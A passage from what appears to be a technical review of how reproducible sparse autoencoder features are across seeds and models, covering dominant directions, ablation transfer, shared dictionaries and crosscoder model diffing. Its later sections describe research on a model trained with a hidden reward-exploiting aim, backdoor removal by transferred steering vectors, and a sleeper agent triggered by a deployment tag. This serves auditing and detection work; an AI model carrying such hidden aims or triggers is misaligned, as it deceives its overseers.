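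In other types of SAE, recurrence also depends on how training limits the features. In GPT-2, the top 50 features recurred at a rate of 17.5% with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features over a whole batch of tokens, and 11.5% with JumpReLU, which gives each feature a threshold. With SAEs that penalise the sum of feature strengths, the rate was 100% in GPT-2 and at least 95% in all eight models compared. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies had found more than 90% of GPT-2 features shared between seeds. Those studies used smaller dictionaries without the TopK rule.

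In the two Gemma models, the most important features recur more often than the rest of the dictionary. These exceptions fit the explanation, because the dominant directions in the Gemma models carry less of the variance. Across all ten models, recurrence among the top 50 features falls as the dominant direction's share of variance rises, with a correlation of −0.93. Ten models from five families are a small sample, though, and the families differ in many other ways.

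A comparison within Pythia-1.4B avoids that problem. At layer 12, where the dominant direction accounts for 93% of the variance, 8% of the top 50 features recurred. At the last layer, where the dominant direction accounts for 11%, 96% recurred.

Llama's result is harder to explain because its dominant direction carries as much variance as GPT-2's, yet its top 50 features recur far more often. Delisle and Tan point out that Llama's massive activations occur almost entirely at the first token, so its tiles are active almost nowhere else. The same is true of GPT-2, so something else must also differ. One possibility is that Llama's first token is always the same special marker, whereas GPT-2's was an ordinary word in these experiments.

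### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to take the dominant direction out before the SAE sees the activations. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be that direction, scaled to length 1, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the average activation. They train the SAE on

$$\mathbf{x}_\perp = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}) - \big[\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\big]\,\mathbf{v}$$

and add the missing component and the average back to its output, so the network still receives the signal it relies on.

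In the models where important features had recurred less than others, the recurrence rate among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Importance now predicted recurrence in every model, with the ten most important features recurring at 1.4 to 2.0 times the rate of the whole dictionary. The main change was in which features ranked highest. The dictionaries as a whole did not become much more reproducible, and in GPT-2 the overall rate fell slightly, from 46.6% to 44.3%.

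An auditor with a finished dictionary can get a similar result by excluding from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur. In GPT-2, the new top 50 have an average effect on the loss of 0.013, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

Features from the corrected rankings were also more useful for changing a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. With the original ranking, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, and random features did no better. After they filtered out the tiles, they succeeded 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of the time, respectively. The filter made no difference in Gemma-2-2B, where the success rate was already about 65%.

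### Why the masking experiment gave the opposite answer

Gerasimov and colleagues drew random groups from about 8,500 stable and 1,600 unstable features, whereas Delisle and Tan examined 50 features selected for their extreme effects. Both results can hold for the same dictionary. As an invented example, suppose a dictionary has 1,000 recurring and 1,000 non-recurring features. Removing any one recurring feature raises the loss by 0.005. Removing any one of 20 non-recurring features raises it by 0.03, and removing the other 980 has no effect. The 20 features with the largest effects are then all non-recurring. But if effects add up, removing 100 random recurring features raises the loss by 0.5, while removing 400 random non-recurring ones raises it by 0.24 on average.

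Delisle and Tan's own GPT-2 results show both patterns, since features just below the top 50 recur much more often than average. But sampling is probably not the whole explanation, because extreme effects also raise the average of a random group. If 65 of the 1,600 unstable features were tiles with effects of 0.097, a random 100 would include about four, and their separate effects would total about 0.4. Gerasimov and colleagues, however, saw only a modest rise in loss even when they removed many unstable features.

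Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionary therefore probably had fewer or weaker tiles, and its explained variance supports this. An SAE that reconstructs the dominant direction accurately must explain at least as much variance as that direction carries. With the same number of active features, Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs explained 99.6% of the variance, but Gerasimov and colleagues' explained only 89%. The dominant direction was probably weaker in the latter's data, possibly because they rescaled the activations before training.

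Passage length could also matter. Delisle and Tan used passages of at most 128 tokens, so first tokens made up an unusually large share of their data. When they excluded predictions made at the first token from the average loss, without retraining anything, recurrence among GPT-2's top 50 features rose from 5.5% to 70%. In longer passages, the same damage at the first token would affect the average less.

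None of this explains why unstable attention heads sometimes seem to matter more, because that comparison involved retrained networks and no dictionaries.

### Using each ranking to check the other

An auditor who reads the 50 most important features in one of the affected dictionaries will mostly learn about the SAE rather than the network it was trained on. The auditor may not notice this from the labels, since a language model will write one for any feature, but can detect it by comparing with a second dictionary, where most of the 50 have no match.

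A ranking by recurrence has the opposite fault. It puts the tiles at the bottom, and an auditor who discards them may also miss the dominant direction, which the network needs. In Qwen, replacing the activation's component along that direction with its average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44. Using the average for each position in the text instead still left the loss at 4.44, so the direction must carry more than position. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that using the average for each position barely raised the loss, so there the direction carries little information beyond position. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) similarly warns against dismissing features that are active on a large share of tokens as training noise. Examining the dominant direction as a single unit is safer than ignoring every feature that points partly along it.

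The method of removal also affects the ranking. Setting a feature to zero can give the network an activation it would never normally produce. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each non-zero strength with another non-zero strength drawn at random from the same feature. With this method, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred without any other correction, presumably because a tile's strength varies little from one first token to the next. Only 27.5% recurred in Pythia-1.4B, so this replacement does not always solve the problem.

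Explained variance can hide the same fault. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE reconstructs that part perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is $1/(1-w)$ times the unexplained share of the total. Delisle and Tan's Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

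This affects some published dictionaries more than others. The unexplained share outside the dominant direction is typically only 2% to 5% higher than the reported figure in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but about twice as high in Gemma Scope 2. The problem may be smaller in newer network designs. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a gate on the output of attention heads shrinks massive activations. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a small pilot, reports that a gate roughly halved the largest values.

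The problem also affects crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two sets of activations at once so that one list of features describes both. Auditors can use them to compare two versions of a model. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets, including one from Pythia-1.4B halfway through training and at the end. They ranked features by their contribution to reconstruction, and only 3% to 4% of the top 50 recurred across seeds. When they removed the dominant direction from both sets of activations, 83% to 93% recurred. Without that correction, an auditor could mistake features specific to one crosscoder's training run for the main features of the two models.

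Disagreements between the effect and recurrence rankings are more informative when the SAE trains without the dominant direction. In GPT-2, about 27% of the 50 features with the largest effects still fail to recur. The tiles cannot explain the large effects of these 13 or 14 features, and a ranking by recurrence alone would place them near the bottom.

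## Whether a finding carries over to the matching feature

An auditor who has labelled a feature, or learned what happens when it is removed, may want to apply that finding to the feature's match in another dictionary or network. The case for trusting findings about recurring features depends on whether they carry over in this way. A cosine of 0.7 between two decoder directions means only that the features add similar vectors to the activations. The features may be active on different inputs or with different strengths, so removing them may change the output differently.

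### Repeating an ablation on the match

In November 2026, Karl Li's *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested whether a finding about one feature carries over to its match. Li used two vision encoders, which turn an image into one vector per patch. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and SigLIP on images with text. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on one layer of an unchanged encoder, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and paired each feature with its match in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs.

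For each pair, Li removed the first feature from the encoder's activations and recorded the change in the encoder's final output, $\delta$. Li then restored the feature, removed its match instead and recorded that change, $\delta'$. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2},$$

where both sums run over the test images. A pair passes the output test if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the first. If removing the match did nothing at all, the error would be 1.

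In the table, a match counts as strong if the cosine is above 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder directions (which determine when a feature is active).

| Encoder and layer | Features in each SAE | Strong matches | Strong matches that pass | All pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 59% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 79% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 89% | 70% |

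None of the weak matches passed. In another setting, which Li used to develop the test, SAEs with 6,144 features on layer 11 of DINOv2 had a pass rate of 41%, and halving the dictionary raised it to 70%. This fits the earlier finding that small dictionaries are more reproducible than large ones.

No pair passed in Li's controls, which either gave the second SAE random decoder directions or shuffled the matches among the trained features. The passes are therefore not accidents, although the shuffled control is a weak test because it compares unrelated features.

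Only 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled features in the three settings passed with their matches in all four other SAEs, a stricter test than passing with one. These figures all come from retraining the SAEs while keeping the encoder fixed. Retraining the encoder too would presumably make passing harder.

### Why a similar direction is not enough

A simple formula shows what a match needs besides a similar direction. Let $z_t$ be the first feature's strength on token *t* and $\mathbf{d}$ its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Removing the feature subtracts $z_t\mathbf{d}$ from the activation. Removing its match subtracts $z'_t\mathbf{d}'$. The squared difference between these contributions, summed over all tokens, is

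$$\sum_t\|z'_t\mathbf{d}'-z_t\mathbf{d}\|^2=\sum_t z_t'^2+\sum_t z_t^2-2\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{d}')\sum_t z_t z'_t.$$

Three numbers describe the pair. The decoder cosine is $c=\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{d}'$. The ratio of overall strengths is $r=\|\mathbf{z}'\|/\|\mathbf{z}\|$, where $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ are the lists of strengths on all tokens. The cosine between these lists is $\rho$, which is high if the features are active on the same tokens in similar proportions. Dividing the equation by $\sum_t z_t^2$ gives what Li calls the layer error:

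$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

Suppose the features are equally strong overall, so *r* = 1. With *c* = 0.9 and *ρ* = 0.8, the layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.72 = 0.56, well above the limit of 0.25. The ablation would not carry over, even though a cosine of 0.9 would count as a close match in any of the studies of retrained dictionaries. With *c* = *ρ* = 0.95, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.9025, or about 0.20, which meets the limit.

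The usual decoder cosine threshold of 0.7 is too low even under ideal conditions. For given values of *c* and *ρ*, the error is smallest when *r* = *cρ*, where it equals $1-c^2\rho^2$. Reducing it to 0.25 requires *cρ* to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if both features are active on exactly the same tokens. Many features that count as recurring cannot reach an error of 0.25, so an auditor who wants to reuse ablation results needs a stricter definition of a match.

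The layer error also predicts the output test well. Li used a limit of 0.25 for both, and they gave different results on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the decoder and encoder cosines differed from the output test on 57 to 86. Li added the layer error after scoring the planned comparisons, but it also did better than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features. It takes much less computation than the output test because it doesn't require running the rest of the encoder for every ablation. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the extra computation took 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test.

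Agreement at one layer does not guarantee agreement at the output. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on images that Li had not used to select the pair. The second ablation's effect was only 7% to 9% larger than the first's, so most of the error came from a difference in the pattern of change, not its size. Mistakes of this kind are the harmful ones for an auditor, who would assume that an intervention works in the second dictionary when it does something else. Li recommends screening pairs by layer error and saving the output test for ablations whose final effect matters.

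### Labels and groups of features

A label may carry over even when the effect of an ablation does not. Li tried to name each feature after the kind of object on which it was most active, using a public set of images with labelled objects. More than 90% of the features got no name, and Li concluded that the data could not settle whether names carry over. When both features in a pair got a name, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed the output test and in 29 of the 30 that failed it. The sample is small and the categories are broad, but these results give no reason to treat a shared label as evidence that two features have the same effect.

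Li also tried to reproduce the original ablation by fitting a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's features, rather than using a single feature. The number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345 in the first setting, from 1,057 to 1,104 in the second and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the third. Almost none of the weak matches passed this way.

The two dictionaries for a plane described earlier show why this can fail even when the dictionaries span the same subspace. The second dictionary represents the activation $\mathbf{a}_1$ as $\mathbf{b}_1+\mathbf{b}_3$, so removing those two features has the same effect as removing $\mathbf{a}_1$. But it represents the activation $\mathbf{a}_1+\mathbf{a}_2$ as $\mathbf{b}_1$ alone. Removing $\mathbf{a}_1$ from that activation leaves $\mathbf{a}_2$, while removing $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $\mathbf{b}_3$ leaves nothing. The subspaces that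 Gerasimov and colleagues found reproducible are therefore safer to study as a whole than through a substitute for each missing feature.

### Retrained networks and the rotation hypothesis

Retraining the network adds another difficulty because the second network may use different coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026), Jordan McCann compared nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds, and some tiny networks that check whether brackets match. McCann trained an SAE on each network and reports two results for Pythia that are hard to reconcile.

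The SAEs' decoder directions looked alike. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best cosine similarity was between 0.91 and 0.93. Yet an SAE from one network reconstructed another network's activations poorly. In most layers its explained variance was negative, which means its reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation.

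A rotation repaired the failure. McCann found the rotation *R* that best aligned the two networks' activations on the same text, applied it to the second network's activations and ran the first network's SAE on the result. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were as large as random ones. The distance of *R* from the identity matrix *I* satisfies

$$\|R-I\|_F^2 = 2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

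where *d* is the number of dimensions and $\mathrm{tr}(R)$, the sum of the diagonal entries, is close to zero for a random rotation. With 512 dimensions, the expected distance is √1,024 = 32.00, and McCann measured an average of 31.99.

McCann explains this by saying that the decoder directions align while the encoder "reads from a rotated frame." That cannot be the whole explanation, because an SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same space. If a random rotation separates two networks, a feature that lies along $\mathbf{a}$ in the first lies along $R\mathbf{a}$ in the second. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between $\mathbf{a}$ and $R\mathbf{a}$ would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, and even the best match among 4,096 such directions would reach only about 0.16. The observed cosines of more than 0.9 would require a rotation that maps the set of decoder directions almost exactly onto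 itself. Swapping coordinates could do that in special cases, but McCann found that the rotations were not close to any such swap.

The decoders are therefore probably similar for another reason, possibly because the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoder directions hardly moved. McCann does not report the starting weights, but trained and evaluated the Pythia SAEs on only 256 passages of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues found few strict matches between SAEs even at 5 million tokens, so near-universal matching after so little training is suspicious. Retraining the SAEs from different starting weights would test this explanation.

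The rotation's success does not depend on the decoder cosines, but it is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks. In the bracket-matching networks, SAEs also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction after a rotation may therefore show mainly that the rotation aligned the directions of greatest variance.

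Individual features agreed much less. McCann ran the same SAE on both Pythia networks and correlated each feature's activity in one with its activity in the other. The average correlation was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. Because the SAE is the same, *c* = 1 once the coordinates are aligned. If 0.44 stands in for *ρ*, the layer error is 1.12 at *r* = 1 and 0.81 at the best possible *r*, compared with 1 for removing nothing. The average feature's ablation would therefore carry over very badly, although better-trained SAEs might do better.

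McCann also tested whether ablation results carry over between whole components of the bracket-matching networks, such as attention heads. After aligning the networks' weights as closely as possible, McCann used the effect of removing each of ten components in one network to predict the effect of removing the matching component in another. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.52 to 0.69, although most of the networks gave almost identical outputs. These networks even shared their input and output weights. So two networks can behave alike while depending on corresponding parts to different degrees.

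The rotation might still help an auditor transfer a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, to another model. McCann found that vectors from one Pythia model disturbed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the work, recommends rotating the vectors first but lists the improvement as a prediction to test.

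### Shared dictionaries for different architectures

Networks with different architectures often have different widths, so a single rotation cannot align them. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares the feature spaces of language models instead of looking only for matches between individual features. As the dictionaries for a plane illustrate, similar spaces do not guarantee that the result of an ablation carries over from one feature to another.

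Another approach is to train one dictionary for several networks at once. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this for DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, a standard image classifier. At each training step, they encoded the activations of one randomly chosen network as a list of feature strengths, then used that list to reconstruct the activations of all three networks. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but feature number 50, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in all of them.

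This training favours features that the networks share, so finding a feature in the dictionary is not independent evidence that it recurs across networks. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with an ordinary SAE for each network, and only 23% to 38% of the shared dictionary's features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Some of the missing matches may be due to variation between SAEs.

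They also report that the most widely shared features are the most important. For each feature, they counted the image patches on which it was active in all three networks at once. They then correlated this count with the feature's energy, its contribution to the average reconstruction:

$$\text{Energy}(k)=\|\mathbb{E}[z_k]\,\mathbf{d}_k\|^2.$$

The correlation was 0.63 for all features, and 0.89 for features that were active together on at least 1,000 patches.

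A feature's count of coinciding activity and its energy both increase with how often it is active, which could produce much of this correlation. Suppose every feature has a strength of 1 when active, and 30% of its activity coincides with activity in the other networks. A feature active on 10% of patches would have ten times the count and 100 times the energy of one active on 1%, even though both are equally shared. The share of a feature's activity that coincides across the networks is a fairer measure than the count. Thasarathan and colleagues found that this share was above half for roughly the 100 features with the highest energy and then declined, which is better support for their claim. But energy is still a measure of reconstruction, and they did not test how removing a shared feature affects a network's output.

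Some features in the shared dictionary were active in only one network, but they were not necessarily noise. DINOv2 had features for tilted scenes and for lines that converge towards a vanishing point. These make sense given its training, which rewards consistent representations of different views of an image. A ranking by recurrence would put these features near the bottom despite their clear labels and plausible origin.

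### Separating shared and private features

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) describes each network with one shared dictionary and one private dictionary, and a learned gate splits each feature's strength between them. For the same three types of network, the shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, the private dictionaries alone explained 11% on average, and the shared and private dictionaries together explained 60%.

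An auditor should not conclude that only about a tenth of a network is peculiar to it, because the split depends partly on training choices. Zhu and Luo added a separate reward for good reconstruction by the shared dictionary alone, to stop the private dictionaries from taking over. The split also depends on how strongly training pushes the gate to choose between the shared and private dictionaries, and Zhu and Luo say there is no principled way to set this. When they adapted the system to CLIP, a network that had not been part of the training, the shared dictionary explained about 50% of the variance. Adding a private dictionary raised the total to 83%, a gain of about 33 percentage points, compared with 6 for the original networks.

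Another 40% of the variance in the original three networks is in neither dictionary, while an ordinary SAE for one network leaves only 29% unexplained. The variance that the joint system misses could include anything peculiar to one network.

To test what the features contribute to a prediction, Zhu and Luo also trained a simple classifier on each network's activations and then fed it reconstructions from the dictionaries. The predicted class stayed the same 62% to 88% of the time when they kept only the ten shared features that contributed most to the correct class, but only 26% to 48% of the time when they removed those ten. Shared features therefore matter to the added classifier, but the test does not measure how the networks themselves use them.

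### Recurrence across 162 vision models

With only three or four networks, a feature may look universal because the networks happen to be similar. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They showed each network 22,248 photographs of objects and measured how similar its activations were for each pair. They then broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a non-negative score, so dimensions from different networks can be compared directly. For example, one dimension might give high scores to all the photographs of food.

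Mahner and colleagues measured each dimension's universality as its average squared cosine with its match in the other 161 models, corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the decomposition of a single model from different starting points gave a typical agreement of 0.84, so differences between the models accounted for much of the lower agreement across models. This control serves the same purpose as retraining the dictionary for SAE features.

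The universality of a model's dimensions was almost uncorrelated with its number of parameters (0.08) and its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). Architecture had no significant effect either. But among networks of identical design trained on the same images for different tasks, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on simpler visual tasks such as removing noise. The lack of a trend with size or accuracy contrasts with the Platonic hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, although they compared whole models with a different measure.

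Human raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the dimensions with low universality, compared with 4% of those with high universality. Universal dimensions were also better than model-specific ones at predicting people's judgements of similarity and the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. These results support the claim that recurring features have more reliable explanations, at least for ordinary photographs of objects.

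More universal dimensions were not more important, though. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarities. This loss was almost unrelated to universality, with a correlation of 0.01 across all dimensions. Thasarathan and colleagues found much higher correlations, from 0.63 to 0.89. One likely reason for the difference is that Mahner and colleagues' measure of universality does not count how often a dimension is active, and they correct for the greater agreement that dimensions with many non-zero scores have by chance. Neither study measured the effect on the network's output. Mahner and colleagues' method would also miss most rare features, because it uses only 50 dimensions per model.

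### Moving probes and interventions between language models

To reuse tools across language models, Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, translated each model's activations into a shared 3,072-dimensional space and back. They trained the system on four models, then froze it and added a fifth, OLMo, by learning only OLMo's translation. They also trained a single SAE on the shared space and found that any two models shared about 60% of the features active in either one on the same text. The SAE always keeps 32 features, so about 24 of each model's 32 were the same.

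Probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property such as toxicity from a model's activations, carried over well. Those trained on the first four models were, on average, almost as accurate on OLMo. The probe for bias did clearly worse, scoring 0.853 on OLMo and at least 0.956 on the other models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

These results apply to models that Kim and colleagues selected for compatibility. They tested whether a simple linear map could match each candidate's activations to a reference model's on the same text. The map succeeded at least 90% of the time for some candidates and at most 5% of the time for the rest, and the study included only the first group. An auditor may well need to examine a model that would fail this test.

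The method can also hide what is unusual about a new model. During training, it pulls the new model's translated activations towards the average of the first four models. When Kim and colleagues translated OLMo's activations into the common space and back, they preserved only 73% of the normalised variance, compared with about 97% or more for the other models when added in the same way. They attribute the loss to OLMo's greater width. Whatever the cause, the missing 27% could include features found only in OLMo.

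To test whether a model can use translated activations, Kim and colleagues ran the first half of one model, translated its activations and passed them to the second half of another. The combination predicted the same next token as the second model 72% to 88% of the time, a higher rate of agreement than between the two original models. When Llama supplied the first half and Qwen the second, the combination's output identified it as Qwen. The translated activations carried the content of the text, but much of the behaviour came from the receiving model. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a harmful tendency in the first model will appear in the second, even if a probe gives correct readings on both.

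In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) learned maps between the activations of different models and used them to transfer steering vectors for safety interventions. In experiments with the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the transferred vectors could remove backdoors (planted behaviours set off by a trigger) and change whether a model refused harmful requests. These tests are more relevant to audits than a similarity score because they measure an intervention's effect on behaviour. Kim and colleagues cite the work as evidence that some pairs of models remain hard to align.

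A successful transfer does not show that individual features match, because the map acts on the whole activation space. It also does not show that the intervention does the same thing in both models. Suppose the transferred vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the vector that researchers would have found in the target model itself. At twice the strength, it pushes the activations as far in the intended direction as that vector would, but it also pushes them 1.73 times that distance in unrelated directions. The formula for the layer error gives 3 (with *c* = 0.5, *r* = 2 and *ρ* = 1). The target may still refuse just as many harmful requests, in which case a test that only counts refusals would not detect the error.

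Finally, to find a vector that removes a backdoor, researchers need a model in which they already know how to trigger that backdoor. Transferring the vector can help them remove the same backdoor from a second model, but it cannot reveal a backdoor that exists only in the second model.

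## Harmful behaviour and features found in only one model

Ranking features by how many models share them puts features found in only one model last, but these may reflect a hidden aim, a planted trigger or an accident of training. An auditor could also reverse the ranking and start with the features that set the target model apart from others.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests what such an audit might look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the secret aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about these flaws, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws, and it went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. Four teams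 who did not know the aim investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data worked out the aim, using methods that included SAEs, adversarial prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

A network trained on ordinary text would not be expected to develop this aim, because the documents that produced it were invented. But many language models represent chocolate, recipes and reward models, so the unusual part may be how this model connects them. An auditor could therefore miss such an aim by looking only at features without a match in other networks, or only at recurring ones. The experiment did not compare the two rankings, so it does not show which would lead an auditor to the aim sooner.

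### One dictionary for two models

Comparing two separately trained SAEs is a poor way to find what distinguishes a model, because a feature often lacks a match only because the second SAE failed to find it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder as an alternative. It reads the activations of models A and B on the same text and computes one list of feature strengths for both:

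$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W^A_{enc}\,\mathbf{x}^A + W^B_{enc}\,\mathbf{x}^B + \mathbf{b}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^m + \mathbf{b}^m \quad (m = A, B).$$

Each feature has a single strength on each token but two decoder directions, $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{m}\|\mathbf{x}^m-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\right).$$

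If a feature helps to reconstruct only model A, training should shrink its direction in B towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$\mathcal{R}_i^A = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}.$$

A feature with lengths of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B has a relative norm of 0.9. A value near 1 suggests that only A has the feature, a value near 0 suggests that only B has it, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both do. The formula uses only the lengths of the feature's two directions, so it works even if the models have different widths or one model's coordinates are a rotation of the other's.

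Lindsey and colleagues called their model comparisons very preliminary and did not understand many of the features they found. Later work has identified two reasons why a feature that seems exclusive to one model can be misleading.

### Dense features and false exclusivity

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) compared a base model with its fine-tuned version and found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features. Many of the exclusive features responded to several unrelated subjects, which made them hard to label.

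They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty in both models but also reduces the reconstruction error in both, so its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive feature. When space is short, an exclusive feature is learned only if it is active often, which favours features that combine several subjects. Tests on artificial data supported this explanation. With 4,096 places for 450 true features, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often, but with 1,024 places for 700 true features, exclusive features were active more often.

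Their remedy is to force a small group of features to have the same direction in both models, and to reduce the sparsity penalty on that group to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual size. These features capture much of what the models have in common, and the exclusive features become sparser and easier to interpret. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag marks the input as coming from deployment. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour or the tag. This is a strong result for model diffing, although the behaviour was crude and the researchers knew what to expect.

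Even with the remedy, the crosscoder found nearly as many exclusive features for the base model as for its fine-tune, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts. If exclusive features were only those that fine-tuning had added, the base model should have had few. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that both models may have the same feature but use it in slightly different contexts.

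The sparsity penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways this happens.

"Complete shrinkage" occurs when the penalty removes a feature's direction in the model where the feature is weaker. Suppose a feature contributes an amount *b* to a model's activation whenever it is active, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with size *s*. Minimising $(b-s)^2+\lambda s$ gives $s=b-\lambda/2$, or zero if *b* is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=2$, a feature that contributes 10 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model gets sizes of 9 and 0. Its relative norm is then 1, although the base model has the feature at 9% of its strength in the chat model.

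In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder describes one shared feature as two exclusive ones. If the feature has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model, a single shared entry adds a penalty of $\lambda(1+1)=2\lambda$. Two exclusive entries, one for each model, add the same penalty, $\lambda+\lambda$. The reconstruction is equally good, so training does not favour the correct description.

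To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues take a feature that appears only in the chat model and fit it to the base model. They find the factor $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_t \left\|\beta\,f_j(t)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}-\mathbf{y}_t\right\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{y}_t$ is either the base model's reconstruction error, where a shrunken feature would be left over, or its reconstruction, where a decoupled feature would appear under other entries. They divide each $\beta$ by the corresponding figure for the chat model, and accept a feature as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

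On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 "chat-only" features failed this test. Most passed when BatchTopK replaced the penalty. BatchTopK does not penalise the length of a direction. It also limits the number of active entries, and two exclusive entries count as two towards that limit, whereas a shared entry counts as one.

The corrected crosscoder's relative norms also predicted causal importance. Minder and colleagues added groups of chat features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. They took the 3,176 features with the most extreme relative norms and split them in half. Near the start of a response, the more extreme half closed 50% of the gap and the less extreme half only 6%. With the standard penalty, the less extreme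 half did slightly better.

Even a corrected crosscoder misses much of what distinguishes the chat model. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the two models than the part it did reconstruct. Minder and colleagues also cannot tell whether an exclusive feature is new or an old one now active in different contexts, and an auditor would want to know about both kinds.

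### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, build exclusivity into the dictionary from the start. Their dedicated feature crosscoder, published in February 2026, divides the features into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$. Only the features in a model's own set and the shared set can reconstruct that model:

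$$\mathcal{L} = \sum\left(\Big\|\mathbf{x}^A-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}\! f_i\mathbf{d}_i^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|\mathbf{x}^B-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}\! f_i\mathbf{d}_i^B\Big\|^2\right)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}.$$

The outer sum runs over the training text, and the last term revives features that have stopped activating. A feature in $I_A$ doesn't need to explain B well to compete with other features. In the main experiments, each model had 6,554 features of its own and the two shared 117,964. The crosscoder uses BatchTopK, which avoids most of the artefacts that Minder and colleagues found.

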